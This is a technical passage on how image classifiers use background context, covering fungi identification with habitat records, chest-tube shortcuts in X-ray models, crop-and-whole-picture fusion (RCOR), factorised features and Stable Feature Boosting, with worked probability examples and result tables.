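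Among the 170 networks trained on each dataset, those that were more accurate on random backgrounds tended to be less accurate on damaged objects. The correlation was −0.94 in the dataset with coloured backgrounds and −0.88 in the dataset with scenes. IRM and four other methods designed to learn causal features raised accuracy on random backgrounds. All five lowered accuracy on damaged objects in the coloured-background dataset, and four of the five did so in the scene dataset.

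The test with damaged objects favours context by design, because the background always matches the label. With coloured backgrounds, ordinary networks scored 95% on the damaged objects but only 87% on undamaged objects from the training distribution, where the colour was sometimes wrong. They had evidently learned to predict the label from the colour. So the experiment doesn't measure how often context helps in real photographs, but it does show that a network can score well on swapped backgrounds and still lose accuracy on unclear objects. Researchers who test only on sets like Waterbirds would never notice that loss.

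### Two similar mushrooms

Suppose a forager photographs a mushroom that could be either of two similar species, A and B, which are equally common overall. Write I for the mushroom's appearance and D for its habitat. If appearance and habitat are independent given the species, then

P(A | I, D) / P(B | I, D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(I | A) / P(I | B)] × [P(D | A) / P(D | B)].

Suppose the photograph is poor, and the cap's appearance in it favours A by 1.5 to 1. The mushroom is growing in a pine wood, which favours B by 6 to 1. The odds for A are then 1.5/6 = 0.25, a probability of 20%. A classifier that ignored the habitat would give A a probability of 60% and would usually be wrong about such mushrooms.

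Now say the photograph is sharp and the gills favour A by 100 to 1. The odds become 100/6, or about 16.7, and A has a probability of 94%. The habitat evidence is as strong as before, but it no longer changes the answer. Multiplying the ratios gives context more influence when the object is unclear, without a special rule for such cases.

The calculation depends on the ratio of 6 to 1. Whether that ratio holds in another region depends on why pine woods and species B go together. The trees and soil of a place help determine both which fungi grow there and what the ground in the photograph looks like. If B lives on the roots of pines, this shared cause will operate wherever there are pines. Picek, Šulc and colleagues (2021), in *Danish Fungi 2020*, give a firmer example: fungi of the genus *Trametes* occur only on wood, and those of the genus *Russula* on soil. Other links come only from collectors'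 habits. If collectors usually pick B and photograph it on a kitchen table, the table predicts B as well as the pines do, but only as long as they don't do the same with A.

The table shows what happens if a classifier keeps using 6 to 1 in a region where the true ratio is different.

| Pine wood in the new region | Poor photograph: true probability of A | Classifier's estimate | Sharp photograph: true probability of A | Classifier's estimate |
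|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours B by 6 to 1, as before | 20% | 20% | 94% | 94% |
| Favours neither species | 60% | 20% | 99% | 94% |
| Favours A by 6 to 1 | 90% | 20% | 99.8% | 94% |

With the sharp photograph, the classifier answers A in every row, and its estimate is at most a few points too low. With the poor photograph, it always answers B, which is correct 80% of the time in the old region, 40% where the habitat has become uninformative, and 10% where the relation has reversed. For the poor photograph, using the old ratio is still better than ignoring the habitat as long as pine woods favour B by more than 1.5 to 1.

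Wrong probabilities can do harm even when the answer doesn't change. Suppose A is edible, B is poisonous, and a poor photograph comes from an oak wood that used to favour A by 6 to 1. The classifier gives A a probability of 90%. If oak woods in the new region favour neither species, the true probability is 60%. Picek and colleagues note that mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one is worse than the opposite mistake, a difference that ordinary accuracy ignores.

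The independence assumption can fail too. If the classifier computes its appearance evidence from the whole photograph, it may already have used the pine needles, and multiplying by the habitat ratio then counts the same evidence twice. For the poor photograph, this lowers the odds for A from 1.5/6 to 1.5/36, and the probability of A from 20% to 4%. For the sharp photograph, the probability falls from 94% to about 74%. Removing the background from the picture is therefore useful even when context is trusted, because it lets the classifier count the context once, at its proper strength.

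### Habitat records and background pixels

Picek and colleagues applied this kind of calculation to 295,938 photographs of 1,604 species, nearly all of them fungi. The photographs come from the Atlas of Danish Fungi, whose volunteers also record the habitat, the date and the substrate, which is the material the fungus is growing on. For a species S, the researchers used

P(S | I, D) ∝ P(S | I) × P(S | D) / P(S).

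Here P(S | I) is the network's output for the photograph, and P(S | D) / P(S) measures how much more common the species is in that habitat than in the training data overall. They used whole photographs and admit that their independence assumption isn't always true, since substrate and season affect both the background and the fungus's appearance.

The method still helped. The best network identified 80.45% of the test photographs correctly without any records. Adding the habitat raised this by 1.50 percentage points, the substrate by 1.13 and the month by 0.95. All three together raised it by 2.95 points, which removed 15% of the errors. The macro F1, a score that gives every species equal weight, rose from 0.743 to 0.796. This larger rise suggests that rare species gained most, perhaps because the network had fewer photographs of them to learn from.

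*FungiTastic* (2024), which introduces another large dataset of fungi, reports similar gains with a smaller network: 2.3 points from habitat, 1.2 from substrate, 0.9 from month and 3.62 from all three together. In both studies, the combined gain is about four-fifths of the sum of the separate gains, so the information in the three records overlaps only a little.

These gains were measured under familiar conditions, because Picek and colleagues divided their photographs into training and test sets at random and each habitat had the same relation to each species in both. Some of the gain may also come from the way the Atlas assigns its labels. When a volunteer proposes a species, the Atlas computes a reliability score that depends partly on how common the species is, where it is known to occur and when it fruits. A find in an unusual place or month needs more support from other users or an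 expert. Context is therefore one cause of the recorded label. Picek and colleagues were preparing a test set with labels from DNA sequencing, which could show how much of the gain remains when context can't influence the label.

Location should help for the same reason as habitat. Picek and colleagues write that the mix of fungi differs between continents, regions and even districts. Their method resembles an earlier one that used the place and time of each sighting to identify birds. Their dataset includes coordinates, but they report gains only for habitat, substrate and month. Location has a practical advantage over scenery because, when the classifier is used in a new region, its owner can replace the old species frequencies with counts from that region without retraining the image network.

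All these gains come from written records. A classifier that has only the photograph must infer the habitat from background pixels, and the evidence that this helps is weaker. Janouskova and colleagues tested it on FungiTastic by training one network on whole photographs, then training a copy further on crops around the fungus. With every species counted equally, the first network was 47.57% accurate and the second 44.96%. BioCLIP, a model similar to CLIP but specialised in biology, was tested without further training and fell from 18.58% on whole photographs to 13.64% on crops.

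They suggest that the background reflects the conditions in which each species grows, and that cropping can remove neighbouring specimens of the same or a related species. But they warn that locating the object is harder and less precise in this dataset. If the box misses the fungus or cuts off its stem, the network loses object features as well as context, so the drop of 2.6 points can't all be attributed to removing the background.

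Another of their experiments is good reason to take the warning seriously. When they used a larger network and cropped the photographs with a detector prompted with "a mushroom", the crops did slightly better than the whole photographs. They also added the written records to both, using the same method as Picek and colleagues.

| Record added | Whole photographs | Crops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 44.0% |
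| Habitat | 47.3% | 48.2% |
| Substrate | 45.4% | 45.8% |
| Month | 45.2% | 45.8% |

It is therefore uncertain whether background pixels help to identify fungi, since whether whole photographs or crops did better depended on the network and the crops used. The benefit of adding habitat information is much clearer: it was 3.8 points for whole photographs and 4.2 for crops, far more than the difference between the two kinds of picture. The larger gain for crops fits the idea that whole photographs already contain some information about the habitat, but the gap is small, and adding substrate information helped whole photographs more than crops.

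Picek and colleagues describe the use of such contextual information as common practice in mycology. This matters for interpretable classifiers because their designers often want explanations like an expert's. A prototype that shows branches may be a flaw in a bird classifier, but a mycologist explaining an identification might well mention the wood the fungus was growing on.

### Cues that defeat the purpose

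The forager wants to know what the mushroom is, and it doesn't matter to her whether the evidence comes from the cap or the trees. But an ecologist might want to find out whether species A has begun to spread into pine woods. A classifier that treats pines as evidence for B will label poor photographs of A in pine woods as B, so the survey will understate the spread. The ecologist needs to know what the mushroom's own appearance shows, even though using the habitat would make more of the individual answers correct while A remains rare in pine woods.

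Clark and colleagues mention a more serious case from medical imaging, in which a model may use chest tubes in place of signs of the disease. Doctors insert a chest tube to drain the air from around a collapsed lung, so a tube on an X-ray is strong evidence that the patient has, or recently had, that condition. The tube is an effect of the diagnosis, and the link should hold in any hospital that treats the condition this way. But the tube is useless if the classifier is meant to find collapsed lungs that nobody has noticed, because doctors insert it only after diagnosing the condition.

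High overall accuracy can hide a classifier's poor performance on untreated patients. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 patients in a collection of X-rays have a collapsed lung, and 80 of them have already been treated with a chest tube. One classifier recognises every tube but only 40% of the untreated cases, so it finds 80 + 8 = 88 of the 100 patients. Another ignores tubes and recognises 70% of both treated and untreated cases, so it finds 70. The first classifier finds more patients overall, but only 8 of the 20 who still need treatment, while the second finds 14.

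The tube's link to the diagnosis disappears among untreated patients. If the classifier will see only those patients, the tube isn't a stable feature, and the case is an ordinary change of environment. But hospitals may well run such a classifier on every chest X-ray, including those of patients under treatment. The tube then predicts the diagnosis as well in use as it did in training, and average accuracy stays high. The classifier's failure on untreated patients, for whom a correct diagnosis is most useful, doesn't show in that average. A cue can therefore have a stable relation to the label without serving the classifier's purpose.

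Removing the background wouldn't solve the problem either. A chest tube lies inside the chest, so a mask that kept only the lungs could leave much of the tube visible. The designer has to ask when a cue becomes available, not where it is. A classifier meant to inform a decision shouldn't use a cue that exists only because someone has already made that decision.

Some cues are objectionable for reasons other than timing, such as the harm that relying on them could cause. A classifier that labels people in hospital photographs "doctor" or "nurse" could gain accuracy by using their sex, and the correlation might be stable across every hospital in a country. The classifier would then mislabel male nurses and female doctors more often than their colleagues. The designer may reasonably accept a lower average accuracy to avoid that, but this is a judgment about fairness that the designer can't make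 just by measuring how stable the correlation is.

The same cue can be acceptable in one use and not in another. A researcher who searches old X-rays to count how many patients had a collapsed lung has good reason to let a classifier use chest tubes as evidence, since treated cases count as much as untreated ones.

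## Classifiers that use context without depending on it

In the mushroom calculation, the habitat mattered most when the photograph was poor. This behaviour is harder to get from pixels alone, because the classifier must first separate the evidence in the object from the evidence in its surroundings. The effort may be worthwhile, since Bersch and colleagues concluded that networks rely mainly on the object but still benefit from context.

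### Classifying the crop and the whole picture

Janouskova and colleagues call their method Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition (RCOR). It starts with a detector that finds possible objects without identifying them. The detector draws a box around each one and gives it an objectness score, which estimates how prominent an object the box contains. RCOR keeps the box with the highest score and any others that score above 0.2.

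A classifier then labels the crop from each box and, separately, the whole picture. Let wₖ be the objectness of crop k and pₖ the classifier's confidence in its label for that crop. RCOR picks the crop with the highest product wₖpₖ, so a crop that shows half an object is unlikely to be chosen even if its label is confident. Let c be the chosen crop, w₁ the highest objectness score in the picture, and p_F the confidence in the label for the whole picture. RCOR gives the crop's label if

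w_c p_c > w₁ p_F,

and the whole picture's label otherwise.

If the chosen crop is also the most prominent one, both answers get the same weight, so the classifier uses the more confident one. Say a cow on a beach has an objectness of 0.6. The classifier labels the crop "cow" with confidence 0.9 and the whole picture "seashore" with confidence 0.7. Multiplying each by 0.6 gives 0.54 and 0.42, so the answer is "cow". If the animal were a blur in a pasture, the crop's confidence might be only 0.3, and the classifier would use its label for the whole picture.

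The table compares the two kinds of input with their combination, which Janouskova and colleagues call fusion. SigLIP2, which they used without further training, matches pictures with text, as CLIP does. EVA-02 is a large ImageNet classifier. For Spawrious, they trained one ResNet-50 on whole pictures and another on crops.

| Model and test set | Whole picture | Crop | Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2, ImageNet | 82.12% | 77.15% | 82.41% |
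| SigLIP2, ImageNet-A | 60.93% | 64.63% | 65.87% |
| SigLIP2, Hard ImageNet | 74.40% | 57.33% | 73.07% |
| EVA-02, ImageNet | 90.05% | 88.56% | 89.29% |
| ResNet-50, Spawrious | 80.90% | 96.38% | 91.91% |

SigLIP2 did better with the whole picture on ImageNet and better with the crop on ImageNet-A, and fusion beat both on each dataset. Some of this gain comes from ensembling, as Janouskova and colleagues acknowledge, since combining two predictions can help even if neither view has special information about the object or the context. The 0.3-point gain on ImageNet is small enough that ensembling could explain all of it. For EVA-02, fusion was slightly worse than the whole picture on ImageNet, though it added 2.4 points on ImageNet-A.

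Some of the benefit of cropping also comes without finding the object. On ObjectNet, a small ConvNeXt was 25.7% accurate with whole pictures, 37.5% with the edges of every picture trimmed, and 39.3% with RCOR's crops. Trimming also produced most of the gain on CounterAnimal's rare backgrounds. Finding the object mattered much more on ImageNet-A, where accuracy was 10.4% with whole pictures, 13.8% with trimmed ones and 30.0% with RCOR's crops.

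On Spawrious, fusion lost 4.5 of the 15.5 points that cropping had gained, so in at least 4.5% of the pictures a wrong answer from the whole picture replaced a right one from the crop. With a ConvNeXt the loss was larger, from 94.3% for crops to 83.0% for fusion. The rule compares the two classifiers' confidence, and a classifier that learned from backgrounds closely tied to the breed may be very confident when it is wrong. RCOR therefore protects against a misleading background only when the misled classifier is less confident than the one that sees the crop. On Waterbirds the loss was small, with worst-group accuracy of 88.5% for whole pictures, 92.1% for crops and 91.4% for fusion.

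Janouskova and colleagues also trained a small network to combine the two predictions. This could help when the test pictures resembled the training pictures, but it didn't generalize well to other datasets. A learned rule can pick up the link between background and label in the training data, which is the problem fusion was meant to avoid.

### Bad boxes and missing context

Cropping reduced accuracy most on Hard ImageNet, which Janouskova and colleagues attribute to the detector's boxes. To check, they gave the detector the correct label so that it would look for the right object. The accuracy of a ConvNeXt trained on crops rose from 72.3% to 80.9%, close to the 81.3% that the ordinary ConvNeXt reached on whole pictures. Fusion with these better crops reached 85.5%.

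But the same boxes reduced the accuracy on crops of an ordinary ConvNeXt, which had never trained on crops, from 76.4% to 66.3%. The better boxes presumably cut away more of the snow around the skis, which this network had been relying on. Poor localisation therefore explains only part of the loss. The 85.5% is also an upper limit rather than a fair estimate, because the detector can't be given the correct label when the classifier is in use.

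### Separate directions in one network

RCOR has to classify each picture several times. Ying and colleagues tried to use context flexibly within a single network. Most of their networks did well with either random backgrounds or damaged objects, but not both. They argue that doing well at both requires factorised features and suitable weights.

A network's final features for a picture form a vector z. The features are factorised if information about the object lies in one subspace, V, and information about the background lies in the perpendicular subspace, V⊥. These are directions in the list of features, not regions of the picture, and either one may draw on every number in the list. We can then split z into z_V and z_⊥. If a is the list of weights that the final layer uses for a class, the score for that class is

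a · z = a · z_V + a · z_⊥.

Ying and colleagues want the object part to count for much more than the background part, but they don't want the background part to be zero. The background then decides only close cases. Suppose a network must choose between "keyboard" and "pillow", and positive scores favour "keyboard". A clear keyboard contributes 4 and a blurred one −0.2, while an office contributes 1 and a bedroom −1. The network recognises the clear keyboard in a bedroom (4 − 1 = 3) and the blurred one in an office (−0.2 + 1 = 0.8), but not the blurred one in a bedroom (−0.2 − 1 = −1.2). With no weight on the background, it would get the blurred keyboard wrong in the office too. With five times the weight, it would get the clear keyboard in the bedroom wrong.

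Ying and colleagues measured factorisation by changing the object in a picture and computing how much of the resulting variation fell within the background's subspace. They measured the weighting by replacing the object and the background in turn and comparing how far the network's features and output moved. They then tried to predict each network's average accuracy on the two tests. Ordinary test accuracy and the training method together explained 51% of the variation in this average among networks when the backgrounds were coloured, and 70% when they were scenes. Adding the measures of factorisation and weighting raised these figures to 96% and 87%. The average was highest at an intermediate weighting, as the keyboard example would suggest.

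Their evidence that these properties cause better generalisation is less convincing. When they rotated the features so that the two subspaces overlapped, accuracy fell by 18% on random scenes but rose by 6% on damaged objects. This looks more like a trade-off between the two tests than proof that a network needs factorised features to do well on both. Shrinking either subspace by a factor of 64 and refitting the final layer changed accuracy on the scenes by less than a point.

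Ying and colleagues also designed a training method to encourage both properties. It adds pictures of objects on random backgrounds, which the network must label by object, and pictures with the object blacked out, which it must label by background. The objective is

L = α₀L_task + α₁L_object + α₂L_background,

where the three terms are the errors on the original pictures, the random backgrounds and the empty backgrounds, and the α's set their weights. The table compares the result with ordinary training.

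| Dataset and test | Ordinary training | Added pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured backgrounds, random pairing | 29.1% | 43.0% |
| Coloured backgrounds, damaged objects | 95.2% | 92.0% |
| Scenes, random pairing | 35.4% | 36.8% |
| Scenes, damaged objects | 71.9% | 73.9% |

Only the networks trained on scenes improved on both tests, but they still misclassified most objects on random scenes. The method also needs object outlines and background labels, although outlines from an automatic segmenter worked about as well as the original ones.

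### Relearning the background in a new place

Giving the background a small fixed weight limits the damage when it is misleading, but the classifier still can't make use of a background whose meaning has changed. If nearly all the animals on sand in a new region are cows, sand is good evidence for "cow" there, even if it was evidence for "camel" in training. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called Stable Feature Boosting, which relearns the connection between background and animal without labels from the new region.

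During training, the method learns one predictor from stable features and another from features whose link to the label varies between environments. In the cow example, the first would ideally use the animal's shape and the second the background. The designer then collects unlabelled pictures from the new region, and the stable predictor labels them. The method uses these labels, some of which are wrong, to fit a new predictor that uses only the background.

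The next step corrects for the wrong labels. Let q be the share of pictures with a given background that the stable predictor labels "cow". Let ε₁ be the share of real cows that it labels correctly, and ε₀ the share of real camels. Then

P(cow | background) = (q + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1).

The method can estimate ε₀ and ε₁ without true labels if the stable predictor is calibrated, which means that it is right 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 80%.

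Suppose it recognises 80% of cows and 80% of camels, and that cows make up 90% of the animals on sand. It will label 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the animals on sand as cows. The correction gives (0.74 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.9, the true share. If camels make up 90% of the animals on grass, the background predictor is right 90% of the time, although only 80% of the labels it learned from were right.

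The last step adds the two predictions as log-odds. Writing L(p) for log[p / (1 − p)], the combined prediction is

L(P(cow | shape, background)) = L(P(cow | shape)) + L(P(cow | background)) − L(P(cow)).

The method subtracts the last term to avoid counting how common cows are twice, since both predictions already include it. For example, an animal on sand might have a shape that gives "cow" a probability of only 20%, in a region where cows and camels are equally common. The shape contributes −1.39 and the sand 2.20, for a sum of 0.81, or a 69% probability of "cow". Without the correction, the sand would contribute only 1.05 and the answer would be "camel".

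Eastwood and colleagues tested this on the coloured digits from the IRM experiment, where shape indicates the right label 75% of the time. They varied how often colour agreed with the label. The table also includes results for an ordinary network retrained on its own predictions in the new environment.

| Colour agrees with the label | Ordinary network | IRM | Ordinary network, retrained on its own answers | Stable Feature Boosting |
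|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.5% | 70.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 90% | 88.5% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 90.5% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 69.9% | 50.1% | 69.2% |
| 10% | 16.4% | 69.6% | 9.9% | 88.7% |
| 0% | 7.6% | 69.4% | 0.0% | 98.9% |

The method is about as accurate as IRM when colour carries no information, and far more accurate when colour is informative in either direction. The first labels must come from stable features, as the retrained ordinary network shows. Its original answers followed colour, so retraining made it follow colour completely, and it got every digit wrong when the relation between colour and label reversed. These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose some training settings using labelled pictures from the test environment, as is usual for this dataset.

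### When the relearning goes wrong

The method assumes that shape and background are independent once we know the label. Picek and colleagues made the same assumption when they combined photographs of fungi with habitat records. Eastwood and colleagues give a simple example in which it fails. In a version with cows, half of all pictures show horns and, independently, half show grass. In one region an animal is a cow only if it has horns and stands on grass, and in another only if it has horns and doesn't stand on grass. Half of the horned animals are cows in both regions, so the unlabelled pictures and the stable predictor's answers look the same in both. No method that relies on these alone could tell whether a horned animal on grass is a cow.

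A less contrived failure occurs when the background affects how well the stable predictor recognises the animal. Suppose cows make up half the animals on sand and half those on grass. On sand the predictor recognises 95% of camels but only 65% of cows, and on grass it recognises 95% of cows but only 65% of camels. Its accuracy is still 80% for each class overall. It labels 35% of the animals on sand as cows, and the correction changes this to (0.35 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.6 = 25%, which is further from the true 50%. The background predictor therefore learns the stable predictor's mistake and reinforces it.

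Photographs could easily cause this problem, since Bersch and colleagues found that an unfamiliar background can interfere with recognising the object. Eastwood and colleagues, however, argue without a full proof that the correction should usually help even when the independence assumption fails. On one artificial dataset that violated the assumption, their method raised accuracy from 75% to 89%.

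The stable predictor must also be better than guessing and stay calibrated in the new place. If it is barely better than guessing, the denominator of the correction is close to zero, so small errors in q become large errors in the result. A change in how common cows are can spoil its calibration.

The gains on more realistic pictures were modest. Eastwood and colleagues trained on three of four styles (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and tested on the fourth, where adaptation added 2 to 3 points. On tissue images from a new hospital, adaptation raised accuracy only from 89.8% to 90.3%, barely above the 90.2% that ordinary training and IRM both reached. They point out that the method can be expected to help only where stable features themselves improve performance in the new environment. Neither test changed the scenery behind an object, so we don't yet know how well the method handles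 cows on beaches. It also needs a batch of pictures from the new place, which an ecologist can soon collect with a new camera trap, so it wouldn't suit a forager with a single photograph.

### Which evidence decided

RCOR shows its user a box, a label for the crop, a label for the whole picture and a score for each label. If RCOR chooses the crop's label, the user knows that label came from pixels inside the box, although the box may include some background. If it chooses the whole picture's label, the user can't tell whether the label came from the background, because the whole picture also contains the object. The scores don't show how much each source contributed, because RCOR chooses one label instead of combining the evidence. Hiding the object in the whole picture would make the explanation clearer. Janouskova and colleagues tried this, but with careful outlines of the object it helped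 noticeably only on Spawrious.

Stable Feature Boosting does show how much each feature contributes. For the animal on sand, a user could see −1.39 from the shape and 2.20 from the background, and conclude that the background had changed the answer from "camel" to "cow". Factorised features would allow a similar split between a · z_V and a · z_⊥, though Ying and colleagues used factorisation to study networks, not to explain single predictions.

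These amounts are only as reliable as the separation between object features and context features. Training encourages one set of features to be stable, but it does not guarantee that they describe only the object. Swapping the background can test this, because the shape's contribution should stay the same.

A prototype network could present its evidence in the same way, by keeping its grass prototype and listing the grass's contribution separately from those of the horns and head. If the grass prototype is deleted but the horn prototype still responds partly to the pasture, the user sees only a horn and can't tell that the network is using the grass.
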